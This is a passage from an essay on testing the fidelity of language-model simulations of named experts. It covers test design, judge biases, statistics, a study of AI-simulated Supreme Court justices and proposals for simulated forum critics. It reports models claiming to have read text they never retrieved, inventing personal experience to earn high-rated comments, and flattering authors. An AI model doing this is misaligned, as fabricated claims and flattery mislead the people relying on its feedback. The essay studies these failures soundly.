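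The probe may be measuring how plausible a statement sounds rather than anything like belief, and users of most commercial models can't run one. The challenge only requires a conversation. If the expert is living, a tester could choose some of the expert's claims that most of the field shares and some that the field rejects, then challenge the simulation on both without giving a reason. If the simulation gives up only the unpopular claims, and the expert has defended them for years, the model's own view is probably affecting its answers. The study tested Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B, so the rates may differ for current models.

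### What the record leaves out

Even a model that used an expert's record perfectly would be limited by what the record contains. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared the Federal Open Market Committee's official votes with transcripts of its private discussions under Alan Greenspan. Members formally dissented 7.5% of the time, but in the discussions they disagreed over interest rates around 30% of the time. A simulation built from the votes would make the members look far more united than they were.

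*How Monetary Policy Is Made* uses the transcripts from 1966 to 1990 to record each participant's preferred policy and their argument for it. Participants who thought monetary policy had strong effects on the real economy were more likely to cite output when arguing for easier policy. Two members could therefore disagree about how the economy works and still vote the same way.

The Fed releases transcripts of its meetings about five years later. A tester could build a simulation of a policymaker from public statements alone, then compare its answers with what the policymaker said in private. Few other professions keep such a record. For most experts, the closest substitute would be to ask them about doubts they have never published.

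Scholars sometimes stop believing their own findings without saying so in print. The psychologist Dana Carney, by contrast, posted a statement that she no longer believed in the "power pose" effects reported in one of her papers. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* describes a later project that invited psychologists to disclose which of their own findings they no longer trusted. The organisers hoped to reduce the stigma of doing so, which suggests that other researchers had kept quiet. A simulation of Carney built only from her journal articles would probably defend power poses. Adding her statement would help, although the older papers might outweigh it, as Dennett's earlier views on robots may have done.

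Other knowledge is never written down. Doctors in the Hodgkin's disease study that Dawes cited could spot telling features in a biopsy, and a simulation trained on their written reports would learn what they had spotted but not necessarily how to spot it. Testing for this requires giving the simulation the raw material, such as a slide or a full draft, because whoever writes a summary has already picked out what matters.

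Records also go out of date, and an expert who has moved to another field or stopped publishing may have no recent documents to add. Sorting the test questions by when the expert answered them would show whether accuracy falls on those answered after the newest document in the collection.

### Exaggerating the best-known themes

A simulation becomes a caricature when it gives true facts about a person too much weight. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, turned answers from a 2020 survey of American voters into profiles containing lines such as "You are a strong Democrat". Simulations with these profiles rated their own party and the opposing party from 0 to 100. The gap between the two ratings was about 15 points wider than among the real respondents.

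Removing the profile lines about whom each person loved and hated reduced the simulated gap to the size of the real one. Adding a line about loving or hating soccer did not change how polarised the simulations were. The main results used GPT-4o mini, and GPT-5.4 mini showed the same pattern. Michailidis and colleagues think the problem may be salience. A survey makes people take a position on subjects they rarely think about, and a profile turns each position into an instruction that always applies.

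An expert's profile could have the same effect. If it says that Peter Singer writes about animal welfare, his simulation may bring up animals when asked about pensions. A tester can remove that line, ask again about pensions, and see how much the answer changes. This test can reveal the problem but doesn't show what the right profile would be. In the voter study, removing enough lines to make simulated Democrats follow opponents at realistic rates also made the simulated voters' feelings about the parties milder than those of the real respondents.

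Newer models still exaggerate. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could write like people from 1831 to 1930, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s. GPT-6 Astra matched the period's style so well that a classifier usually dated its text to within four years of the target. Yet dialogue for nineteenth-century novels often included "thees and thous" that did not fit the context, and some female characters became exaggeratedly pious. The models were imitating types of writer rather than named experts, but they could easily exaggerate a philosopher's famous thesis in the same way.

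Caricatures can score well on identifiability, so exaggeration needs its own measure. *Shachi* (2025) describes CoMPosT, an early test from 2023 that measured exaggeration separately from whether a simulation differed from the model's default answers. Caricature can be consistent with Peng and colleagues' finding that simulations are too alike, because simulated Democrats can be both too similar to one another and too different from Republicans. A simulated expert may likewise be too typical of their school and too hostile to its rivals.

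### Will better models and more material close the gap?

Optimists expect larger models, longer prompts and richer interviews to solve most of these problems, and good evidence supports them. When Underwood and colleagues asked for short passages in a period voice, GPT-4o scored 26, GPT-4.1 scored 44 and GPT-5.6 scored 72, on a scale where real passages averaged 90. GPT-6 Astra scored 71, so the latest model brought no gain. Reasoning models could also tell their own weak answers from real passages when shown both, choosing the real one 71% to 84% of the time, so they might improve by criticising their drafts.

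Newer models are not better at every kind of simulation. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) compared twelve models and found that smaller ones often did better than larger ones. All twelve are now behind the best available, but the result is a reason to test each new model rather than assume it is better. Part of the problem may be how developers train models after the initial stage. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) notes several studies in which models with this further training gave similar answers whichever person they were simulating. More of the same training would not obviously help, but training aimed at this problem might. Do and colleagues used fine-tuning to raise their score for selective changes of mind by up to 0.56.

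The evidence on longer profiles is mixed. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) found that more detailed and realistic profiles brought the overall distribution of simulated personalities closer to human norms, and attributed most reported faults to a lack of detail. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) found that more complex profiles made simulated people less distinct from one another. Both findings could be right, because a simulated group can have a realistic mix of personalities even if nobody in it matches a real person. The second finding is more worrying for someone simulating one expert.

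It also matters who supplies the detail. When a language model fills in a profile, it tends to invent someone rather cheerful. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that descriptions became more positive as the model added more detail, with words like "love", "proud" and "community" prominent. Interviews avoid this because the detail comes from the person. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that interviews may also reduce caricature, since people talk about what matters to them. Consistent with this, Park and colleagues halved most distortions by using interviews and surveys.

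Leakage, shallow roles and caricature all look reducible, though perhaps not by the same change. Deeper training can make a role more stable but also harder to change, and a more capable model has more knowledge to keep out of the simulation. Better scores would also not solve Hoffman's problem, that a model can match outputs without using the same process. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), though optimistic about the field, calls a version of this problem "alienness".

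The gaps in the record are harder to close. Even with a larger model or a longer prompt, there is no record of a doubt that nobody wrote down. An interview can recover recent changes of mind and doubts the expert is willing to share, but not skills the expert can't describe. Watching the expert at work might capture some of those skills. If the expert has died, there may be nobody left to ask. An interview today also can't include an objection that will change the expert's mind next year. The simulation would have to predict that response from how the expert has dealt with earlier objections, and a published record may contain few examples.

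## How should a test of fidelity be built?

Suppose a foundation relies on a biologist to decide which research proposals to fund, and wants a simulation of her so that applicants can get an early opinion. The foundation could test the simulation in six steps:

1. Choose the layer of fidelity to test.
2. Collect held-out cases.
3. Get the biologist's answer to each case twice.
4. Put the same cases to the simulation, the generic baseline and a simulation of somebody else.
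5. Remove style cues from any text that people or models will rate.
6. Write down the analysis before seeing any results.

### Choosing the layer and the cases

The intended use determines which layer of fidelity to test. Applicants want to know whether the biologist would fund their proposal and why, so the foundation needs to test both judgments on new cases and the reasons for them. A yes-or-no verdict on each of 100 proposals tests the judgments, and a short explanation of each lets raters assess the reasons separately.

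The model must not have seen the expert's answers. Developers train models on much of the public web, and published tests often end up in the training data. This problem, called *contamination*, seems to be getting worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four models by letting them keep writing after they had answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers, although none of them was in its prompt. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. When the researchers gave no credit for questions a model had reproduced, ERNIE fell from first to last of the four.

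Testers can't count on detecting contamination afterwards. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable detection method. An expert's reasoning may also reach the training data indirectly, for example if the biologist rejected a proposal and then explained why on a podcast.

One precaution is to use cases from after the model's training data ends, but newer cases may also be harder. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical test, 32 of 38 models did worse on cases published after their training data ended. Contamination may have raised their scores on the older cases, but the models may also have lacked recent medical knowledge. Unpublished proposals are safer if the foundation turns off the model's web search. The foundation should draw them at random from the proposals it normally receives.

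### Getting the expert's answers twice

The biologist should answer all 100 cases before she sees any simulated answers. She should answer them again a few weeks later, in a different order and without seeing her first answers. If the gap is too short, she may remember them and seem more consistent than she is, but if it is too long, she may have changed her mind for good reasons.

At five minutes a case, two rounds of 100 cases would take the expert nearly 17 hours. She could repeat only a random 30 cases, but the test–retest ceiling would then be less certain. If she agreed with herself 85% of the time, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points with 30 cases and 7 with 100.

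### Running the controls

The foundation should build the simulation, the generic baseline and the other-person control on the same model with the same settings. The other person should be a biologist in the same field with a similar amount of published work, because a simulation of someone from an unrelated field, such as a poet, would be too easy to beat.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used both controls. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies, choosing one or neither. Models then predicted each annotator's choices from up to eight of that person's earlier ones. In the setup the researchers recommend, which included the annotator's spoken explanations in the examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 58% of choices about harmlessness, compared with 48% for the generic baseline. Averaged over all setups, an annotator's own examples worked slightly better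 than other annotators' examples, by about 3 points on harmlessness and 4 on helpfulness.

But on average the simulations did not significantly beat a rule that always gave the annotator's own most common answer, so the foundation should include this rule as well. If a reviewer rejects three out of four proposals, always answering no scores 75%, and a simulation could match that score by learning only that the reviewer is strict.

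### What 72 out of 100 means

Suppose the test produces these results:

| Source of the answers | Matches with the biologist's first answers |
|---|---|
| Her own second answers | 85 |
| Simulation | 72 |
| Generic baseline | 68 |
| Simulation of another biologist | 66 |

The simulation's score is 72/85 of the ceiling, or about 0.85, but the baseline reaches 68/85, or 0.80, without any of her documents. Her documents added four cases out of a possible 17. Her simulation scored six cases higher than the other biologist's, but part of that gap may be because the wrong documents hurt performance, as they did in the study by Gu and colleagues.

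Four cases could easily be luck. Suppose the simulation was right and the baseline wrong on 14 cases, and the reverse was true on 10. Both were right on 58 and both were wrong on 18, and those 76 cases can't show which is better. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard way to compare two classifiers on the same items, therefore uses only the other 24:

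χ² = (14 − 10)² / (14 + 10) = 16/24 ≈ 0.67.

The result would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 would happen about 54% of the time.

This does not show that the documents are useless. The result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 cases to a gain of about 14. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends working out in advance how many questions a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 4 percentage points, if the two systems give different answers 24% of the time, the foundation would need

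n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.24 / 0.04² ≈ 1,200 cases.

No expert is likely to assess 1,200 proposals twice. With 100 cases, the gain would have to be about 10 to reach significance, so tests of a single expert can realistically detect only large improvements.

The 32 cases that the baseline gets wrong are the most informative. A simulation that ignored the biologist's documents would always give the model's default answer, which matches hers on the other 68 cases but on none of these. The simulation got 14 of the 32 right. It departed from the default 24 times in total, and if it had done so at random, only about eight of those departures would have been among the 32. So it seems to predict, to some extent, where she disagrees with the default, although its other ten departures were new mistakes.

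A less exciting explanation is that some proposals are borderline. Almost any change to the prompt might tip the model's answer on these, and the biologist is also more likely to disagree with the default on them. The other-person control can help distinguish the explanations. If the other biologist's simulation also gets 13 of the 32 right, the departures probably show only which cases are close. If it gets five, the right person's documents probably matter.

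He and colleagues did a similar analysis of cases in which an annotator disagreed with the majority, so always following the majority would score zero. The simulations matched the annotator in 36% to 37% of these cases, only slightly more than the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three options.

No simulation could be expected to get all 32 right, because the biologist changed her own answer on 15 of the 100 cases. On each of those 15, the baseline matched one of her answers and missed the other, so seven or eight of them are probably among the 32. That leaves about 24 cases where she consistently disagrees with the baseline. The foundation should report these cases separately and read her explanations of them, which show what she adds to generic advice.

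### Fixing the analysis in advance

The scores also depend on the tester's choice of model, prompt, documents and settings, and on how the tester handles a reply such as "it depends". Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, used 66 defensible setups to rerun a published simulation of survey respondents. The correlation between the simulated and human data in how answers to different questions were related ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tried 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the opposite.

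Another run takes little effort, so a tester can try many setups and report the best one without meaning to mislead. If two equally good systems differ on 24 cases, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about five cases (√24 ≈ 4.9). Someone who tried several prompts and kept the best could easily find a four-case gain even if the biologist's documents added nothing.

Vaccaro recommends preregistration, which means publicly committing to the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting the data. Her template covers the exact model version, the full prompt, the rules for excluding replies, and how many prompts the researcher had already tried. It also covers the version and prompt of any model used to score the answers. The foundation could adjust its prompt on a separate set of older proposals, then freeze it and run the 100 cases once.

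Researchers who preregister a test can still try new ideas later, as long as they label them as unplanned. Park and colleagues preregistered their core analyses, but state that they had not originally planned the simulation combining interviews and surveys, which was their most accurate without fine-tuning.

### Putting the reasons into neutral prose

Anyone can check whether two verdicts match, but comparing explanations takes judgment, and raters may recognise the biologist by her phrasing. To hide her style, the foundation can have a model rewrite her explanations and the simulated ones in the same plain prose. These versions should have similar lengths and formats and no favourite phrases or nicknames, but should keep every claim and how confidently it was made. Raters who know her work then judge whether she would reach each verdict, and whether she would reach it for the reasons given.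 In the Dennett experiment, such rewriting would have removed the nickname "Dave", which gave away the real answer.

Rewriting can introduce errors, such as repairing a gap in an argument or turning "probably" into "certainly". The biologist should therefore check some of the rewritten versions of her own explanations, and someone else should compare some of the rewritten simulated explanations with the originals.

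Raters also shouldn't know which explanations are the expert's. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports that model evaluators sometimes reversed their verdict on a pair of texts when researchers swapped the labels identifying which was human, even though the criterion stayed the same.

### Using a model as the scorer

Few people know an expert's work well, so researchers often ask a language model to score the answers. But the model may not be very good at recognising who is speaking. In *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), models read a short exchange and chose which of four or five people was speaking. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 69% of the time, compared with 91% for human participants. These models are old now, and the test included only exchanges that another model had found difficult, so current models may do much better on ordinary ones.

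Judges do better when asked narrower questions. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* compared asking a judge for one overall score with asking about a single dimension, such as the stance taken toward the listener. On its harder personality test, the judge's ability to tell better matches from worse ones rose from 0.72 with the overall score to 0.77–0.79 with a single dimension, where 0.5 is guessing.

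Model judges can also reward replies that only look personalised. *APM* (2026) found that they gave such replies higher scores even when the model writing them had no information about the user. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), several open-weight judges preferred replies that explicitly mentioned facts about the user, while such mentions made little difference to human raters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked these replies down. A judge that rewards explicit mentions might favour a simulated biologist who keeps bringing up her best-known theory.

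*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) describes another bias, in which a judge penalised interpretations for going beyond a speaker's literal words, even when people thought the interpretations were right. The judge also gave top marks to some interpretations that did little more than repeat the topic. This bias is especially unhelpful for new cases, where a good simulation has to go beyond what the expert has written and the judge might therefore prefer a worse one.

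Models that judge answers also tend to prefer their own. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) studied this with reading-comprehension questions. Replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to prefer that answer when it was wrong. But the bias came back stronger when the judge first rewrote the competing answer in its own style; with the styles alike, the judge chose the answer it agreed with.

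Neutral prose therefore helps human raters concentrate on substance, but doesn't stop a model judge from rewarding answers that match its own. If the foundation used the same model to simulate the biologist and to judge the simulation, the model would probably approve of its own default answers, including the 32 that the biologist rejects. Adding judges may not solve this. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) notes that using several judges reduces the variation between them but not the biases they share.

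A better solution is for the biologist to score some of the explanations herself. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses human scores to estimate the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of good answers it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of bad answers it rejects. If the judge passes a share p of all the explanations, the standard correction is

true share = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

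Suppose the judge passes 90% of the explanations the biologist accepts, but also 40% of those she rejects, so its specificity is 0.6. If it passes 70% of the simulation's explanations, the corrected figure is (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1), or 60%.

The baseline needs its own correction. Suppose 60% of its explanations are good too, but the judge passes only 20% of its bad ones because they sound less like the biologist. The judge would pass 62% of the baseline's explanations, and the simulation would appear eight points better even though the two are equally good. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that in close comparisons even a small remaining bias can make the worse system look better.

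### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

The biologist's 100 answers can also help the foundation estimate what share of the year's 1,000 proposals she would fund. Researchers who simulate whole populations have a similar problem, and *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of dealing with it.

The informal approach is to show that simulated answers resemble people's answers in one setting, then use simulations in place of people in a related setting. Hullman and colleagues argue that this can be useful for exploring ideas but can't support firm conclusions about people. The resemblance may come from contamination, in which case it might not extend to new material. Small errors can also matter a lot if they are related to what the researcher is studying. For example, a simulation that was slightly too generous to famous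 laboratories and too harsh on others might fund the right number of proposals overall, but a researcher using it would draw the wrong conclusion about whether the biologist favours famous laboratories. In a demonstration that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet a statistical analysis using them had a bias of roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

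The alternative is *statistical calibration*, which uses some real answers to measure the simulation's error and correct for it. One method, prediction-powered inference, estimates an average as

H − λ(S₁ − S₂),

where H is the average of the real answers, S₁ is the simulation's average on the same cases, S₂ is its average on the cases with no real answers, and λ is the weight given to the simulation. Suppose the biologist funds 40 of her 100 proposals, and the simulation funds 52 of the same 100 and 55% of the other 900. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.40 − (0.52 − 0.55) = 0.43. The correction removes the simulation's excess generosity, but keeps its indication that the other 900 proposals are slightly better.

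Calibration usually makes estimates only a little more precise. Hullman and colleagues cite a study in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones improved precision by at most as much as adding 1,275 human decisions would have. In the foundation's case, the simulation's verdicts would correlate with the biologist's at about 0.46. At best, calibration would multiply her effective number of answers by 1/(1 − 0.46²), making her 100 answers as informative as roughly 125.

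The method can work for one expert if cases take the place of people. The 100 proposals must be a random sample of the same pool, and the biologist's standards must not change during the year. The method corrects only averages, so it can help estimate how often she would say yes, but not whether she would fund a particular applicant's proposal.

A simulation can get the average right while capturing almost nothing about individuals. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used simulations of people in the Twin-2K-500 dataset to reconstruct 12 experiments. In one, changing how a choice was framed shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the simulations' answers by 0.94. But the correlation between each person's deviation from the average for their version of the question and their simulation's deviation was only 0.003. Those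 simulations used GPT-4.1-mini. With the newer GPT-5.4, the correlation averaged 0.22 in a study of political attitudes that should have been easier. Success at simulating a population is therefore weak evidence that a model can simulate one expert.

### Combining the three kinds of test

Tests of style, prediction and blinded rating can give different results, and the pattern of results is informative. In this table, a simulation passes the prediction test if it clearly beats the controls on held-out cases. It passes the rating test if people who know the biologist accept its verdicts and reasons when they are written in neutral prose.

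| Style | Prediction | Blinded rating | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | Fail | It imitates her voice but not her judgment |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | It has much of her judgment but sounds like a chatbot |
| Either | Pass | Fail | It reaches her verdicts for different reasons, so it may fail on unusual cases |
| Either | Fail | Pass | It matches her published views, or the raters' idea of her, better than her current judgments |
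| Pass | Pass | Pass | It is a good simulation for cases like those tested |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | It may be no better than the generic model |

When prediction and rating conflict, the raters may be wrong about the biologist's current views, as the experts may have been about Dennett's. If she is available, the foundation can show her the disputed explanations in neutral prose and ask which she would accept.

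The foundation's result, 14 cases won and 10 lost, is neither a pass nor a clear fail on prediction. More random proposals would help, but she would agree with the default on most of them. The foundation could also ask her for unpublished proposals on which she expects most colleagues to disagree with her, and score those separately from the random 100.

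## Are simulated experts useful as critics and red-teamers?

Red-teaming here means searching a plan or an argument for flaws. Someone who asks a simulated expert to do this may want both criticism that improves the draft and advance notice of what the real expert would say about it. A simulation can provide one without the other. If a simulated economist points out that a tax proposal ignores people who would move abroad to avoid the tax, the author should deal with the problem whether or not the real economist would have noticed it. A simulation that correctly predicted the economist's dislike of the title would be faithful but not much help.

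It is easier to check whether a simulated expert's objection is useful than whether the real expert would have raised it. Suppose a simulated economist objects that a proposed tax rise would make people leave. The proposal's author can judge the objection by looking up how many people left after earlier tax rises, regardless of who raised it. Checking whether the real economist would have raised it requires asking the economist or finding a record of what they said about the same proposal.

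### Simulated Supreme Court justices

The US Supreme Court publishes transcripts of oral arguments, in which the justices question each side's lawyers. Lawyers often prepare in practice hearings called moot courts, and clients with enough money can hire former judges to run them. Other lawyers rehearse alone. Dale Ho, a civil liberties lawyer, practised in front of a mirror and turned over index cards at random to interrupt himself with questions. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could offer better practice than rehearsing alone.

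The researchers, from Princeton and Stanford, used transcripts of 62 cases, divided into 168 sections that each began with one advocate's opening statement. A simulator received the facts of the case, the legal question, the conversation so far and the name of the justice who spoke next. It then wrote that justice's remark.

The researchers built the simulators from five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The basic prompt assigned the model the role of a particular justice. A second prompt added a short profile of the justice's legal philosophy, condensed from legal scholarship. A third kept the profile but changed the setting to the final of a student moot court competition and included an instruction to point out even the smallest logical errors. The researchers also ran three of the models as agents, which could search the case's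 filings and look up the justice's voting record before speaking.

Zhang and colleagues scored realism and usefulness separately. For realism, law students and graduate researchers in AI and law read an argument up to some point, then chose the more realistic of two possible remarks by the next justice. They could also declare a tie or mark both as bad. The real remark was one of nine candidates. The win rate counts a tie as half a win. The last column ranks the eight simulators by usefulness, measured as how many of the legal issues in the real argument their questions touched.

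| Source of the remark | Realism: win rate (%) | Usefulness: rank for issues touched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, agent | 55.6 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompt | 54.6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o, prompt | 51.0 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompt | 49.3 | 2 |
| The real justice | 41.1 | – |
| GPT-4o, agent | 40.1 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompt | 35.5 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompt | 32.9 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, agent | 21.4 | 6 |

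Four simulators scored higher than the real justices, but Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that the models were better. The prompts told the models to probe the advocate's argument, whereas a real justice sometimes makes a neutral comment about procedure or logistics. A rater choosing between a pointed legal question and such a comment may well choose the question, even if the comment is what the justice said.

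There are other reasons for caution. The win rates include each candidate's comparisons with the other simulators, even the weak ones, so they are not head-to-head scores against the real justices. Each candidate faced each rival 19 times, for 152 comparisons in total, so the whole ranking seems to be based on about 19 moments in the arguments. None of the raters had taken part in an argument before an appeals court, and some may not have known a particular justice's habits well enough to notice an uncharacteristic question.

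The models did much worse on a second test of realism. GPT-4o wrote 150 statements by advocates that a justice should challenge. Fifty were rude or flippant, 50 provoked the justice politically, and 50 conceded much of the advocate's case to the other side. Even the best simulators objected to rudeness less than 40% of the time, and to political provocation or concessions less than 10% of the time. In one example, the advocate suggests that perhaps everyone should start "wearing fedoras and smoking cigars in court again". A simulated justice built on Llama rebuked him for being flippant, but one built on GPT-4o went straight on to the wording of the rule.

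The true rates of objection may be somewhat higher. Another model, Qwen3-32B, classified which responses counted as objections, and one of the published examples of failure is debatable. After a government lawyer abandons his position, the simulated justice restates the position the lawyer had held "until a moment ago" and asks, "Is that still your position?" Many people would count that as noticing the change. No real justice faced the same statements, so nobody knows how often one would have objected. But even if the true rate of objection to an advocate switching sides were two or three times higher, the simulators would still usually have missed the switch, which is a serious fault in a critic.

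### Did the simulated questions help?

To measure usefulness, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o list the legal issues raised in each of 30 sections. They then gave each simulator the advocate's opening statement and collected three questions from each of the nine simulated justices, for a total of 27 per section. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60% of the issues. When a question had to cover every part of an issue, the best simulator covered only 41%.

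In one tax case, for example, the issue was whether decisions by the tax authority's appeals office are formal and binding, or informal with no future legal effect. One simulated question was why such a decision could not be appealed. This counted as touching the issue but not as covering it. Preparing an answer to the simulated question would probably have helped a lawyer with the real one, so the looser measure seems reasonable for practice.

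The share of issues a simulator touches doesn't account for irrelevant questions. A simulator could touch 60% of the issues and also raise a dozen that no justice cared about, which would waste a lawyer's preparation time. Coverage also varied by section, with the best simulator for each touching about half of the issues in some and around 90% in others.

The simulators were also fairly good at finding bad arguments. The researchers wrote 176 test cases with GPT-4o, in which the advocate's last answer contained one of ten kinds of flaw, such as a false choice between two options or a misstated precedent. The best models caught more than 80% of the flaws for seven of the ten kinds. When an advocate claimed that an employee from a majority group would always face discrimination, the simulated Justice Alito called it "a rather breathtaking statement" and asked whether the advocate really meant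 every future decision. All the models did poorly on unrepresentative samples and on arguments that confused absolute numbers with percentages. Those flaws are common in policy papers and scientific drafts, so a user with such a draft should probably check its statistics another way.

Across the eight simulators, the rankings for realism and for issues covered had a correlation of −0.21, which with so few systems amounts to no relationship. The prompted version of gpt-oss-120b covered the most issues but raters placed it seventh for realism, partly because it often confused which side the advocate was on. The prompted version of GPT-4o ranked third for realism and last for issues covered. Someone choosing a simulator by how much it sounded like the Court could easily have chosen one that missed more of what the Court would ask.

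A combative tone was also a poor guide to a simulator's usefulness as a critic. The simulated questions were more adversarial on average than the real ones, yet the same simulators let outrageous conduct go unchallenged. The simulators asked a hard legal question at nearly every turn, while real arguments include background inquiries, jokes and remarks meant for the other justices. Most of that variety doesn't matter when a lawyer is practicing for an argument, but a simulated justice who challenges everything gives the lawyer little idea of which points would bother the real one.

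### Would that justice have asked it?

The study is decent evidence that simulated justices can give a lawyer useful practice, but much weaker evidence that they reproduce particular justices. The test of issue coverage pooled all nine justices, so the simulator got credit even if the simulated Alito raised an issue that only Justice Kagan had raised. Every prompt also named a justice, so there was no generic baseline. A model told only to question the advocate like a tough appeals judge might have covered just as many issues.

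The simulations may have captured some differences between individual justices. GPT-4o wrote a higher share of neutral questions for Chief Justice Roberts than for Alito, which matches earlier research on how the two men question lawyers. Most simulators matched the tone of the real remark about 70% of the time, but this is hard to interpret because most real and simulated remarks were adversarial. Adding the written profile made no noticeable difference to tone. The profiles may have repeated information already in the models' training data, since the justices are among the most written-about judges in the world. Or the models may have been able to identify a justice's philosophy from the profile without this affecting how they asked questions.

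The moot court prompt did make every model more adversarial. That prompt contained the same profile, so the change came from the new instructions. At least for tone, telling a model what kind of criticism to give worked better than telling it more about the critic. These models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones might make better use of a profile.

### Why give the critic a name?

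One argument for naming the critic is that it might make a model's feedback less agreeable, a benefit that has little to do with fidelity. In August 2024, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern discussed with Oliver Habryka, who runs the internet forum LessWrong, how the site might use language models. Gwern's *Virtual Comments* proposes that authors get comments on their drafts from simulations of well-known forum members before publishing. Gwern thought that asking a chatbot to "criticize this essay" was hardly worthwhile, because training has made chatbots too agreeable, and they flatter the author or state the obvious. Asking for a particular person's comment might avoid this, and most models were trained on text from LessWrong, so they have learned how its prominent members write.

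In outline, Gwern's plan is for the forum to fine-tune a model on all its posts and comments and their vote scores. If that was too expensive, the forum could put the posts and comments in the prompt instead. For each draft, the model would write a comment in the voice of each chosen member, then predict the comment's score. The software would discard comments with low predicted scores, since Gwern would rather waste computing than an author's time. The author could vote on the rest or perhaps argue with them, and they would disappear when the post was published.

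Gwern also argued that if even a language model can predict an obvious objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the author may as well deal with it in advance. Yudkowsky founded the forum and is best known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, and Gwern notes that he seldom comments there now. This use demands less fidelity because the simulation needs to predict only the objections that Yudkowsky's past writing makes obvious. It doesn't have to predict his response to a new idea, which is where simulations are weakest.

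A simulated Yudkowsky isn't needed to avoid blandness, though, if an invented critic works as well. *Virtual Comments* mentions some success with characters named things like "Skeptic", but says simulations of real people will probably work better. A forum could test this by generating comments on the same draft from a simulated Yudkowsky, an invented sceptic and a plain request for criticism, then removing the names. Authors would say which comments led them to change something. The results with the moot court prompt suggest that blunt instructions would provide much of the benefit.

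### Invented experience

Gwern worried most that the simulated members would claim experience they didn't have. Habryka had shown him comments that a model wrote when asked for high-scoring ones. LessWrong readers reward evidence, and a highly rated comment often reports personal experience, so a model imitating one may invent the experience. In Gwern's example, someone posts a new idea, x, and a simulated Gwern replies, "I've tried x over 100× and it never worked!" If the real Gwern had done that, it would be one of the most valuable comments the author could get, but the idea may be so new that nobody could have tried it.

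The same filter that removes dull comments could therefore favor fabricated ones. Gwern saw no obvious way to ask for good comments that relied only on published work or pure reasoning, and suggested that ignoring predicted scores when choosing comments might work better. Chatbots invented less than models without that later training, but their comments were also blander.

Zhang and colleagues saw a version of this problem when some of their simulated justices said they had "looked at the text" of a statute, even though their searches had not returned the relevant passage. This suggests that users can judge an objection by reading it only if it consists of reasoning. If it depends on something the critic claims to have seen, tried or counted, they should give it no weight until they find the evidence elsewhere.

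### What users say about simulated Yudkowskys

Some people already ask models to comment as Yudkowsky, and their reports are mixed. One enthusiast says that a leading model starts to think like a person when given that person's writings and a clever prompt, and that replicas of AI safety researchers could greatly speed up their field. A more sceptical user often asks simulations of Yudkowsky and other forum members to comment on drafts, but finds that the answers lack the highly original insights the real Yudkowsky often has. This user thinks a much better simulation might need a thousand pages of Yudkowsky's unedited thoughts, which only Yudkowsky could supply.

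These impressions are compatible with each other, but they are not enough to establish how good the simulations are. The sceptic doubts that Yudkowsky would have written the comments but keeps asking for them, presumably because some of them help. The insights missing from the simulation may be the ones that matter most to an author who has already thought of the obvious objections.

One prompt in an early proposal for simulating safety researchers described the world's top expert on AI alignment without naming a real person. This expert agrees with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that misaligned AI threatens the world, and expects self-improving AI before 2030. Such a critic might find flaws in a safety plan, but would be a poor choice for challenging those assumptions because the prompt tells it to accept them. A commenter on the proposal suggested having the real researchers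 answer the same questions and rate how well the model could stand in for them. That would be a much better test than users' impressions, at least if the researchers wrote their answers before seeing the model's.

### Grammarly's Expert Review

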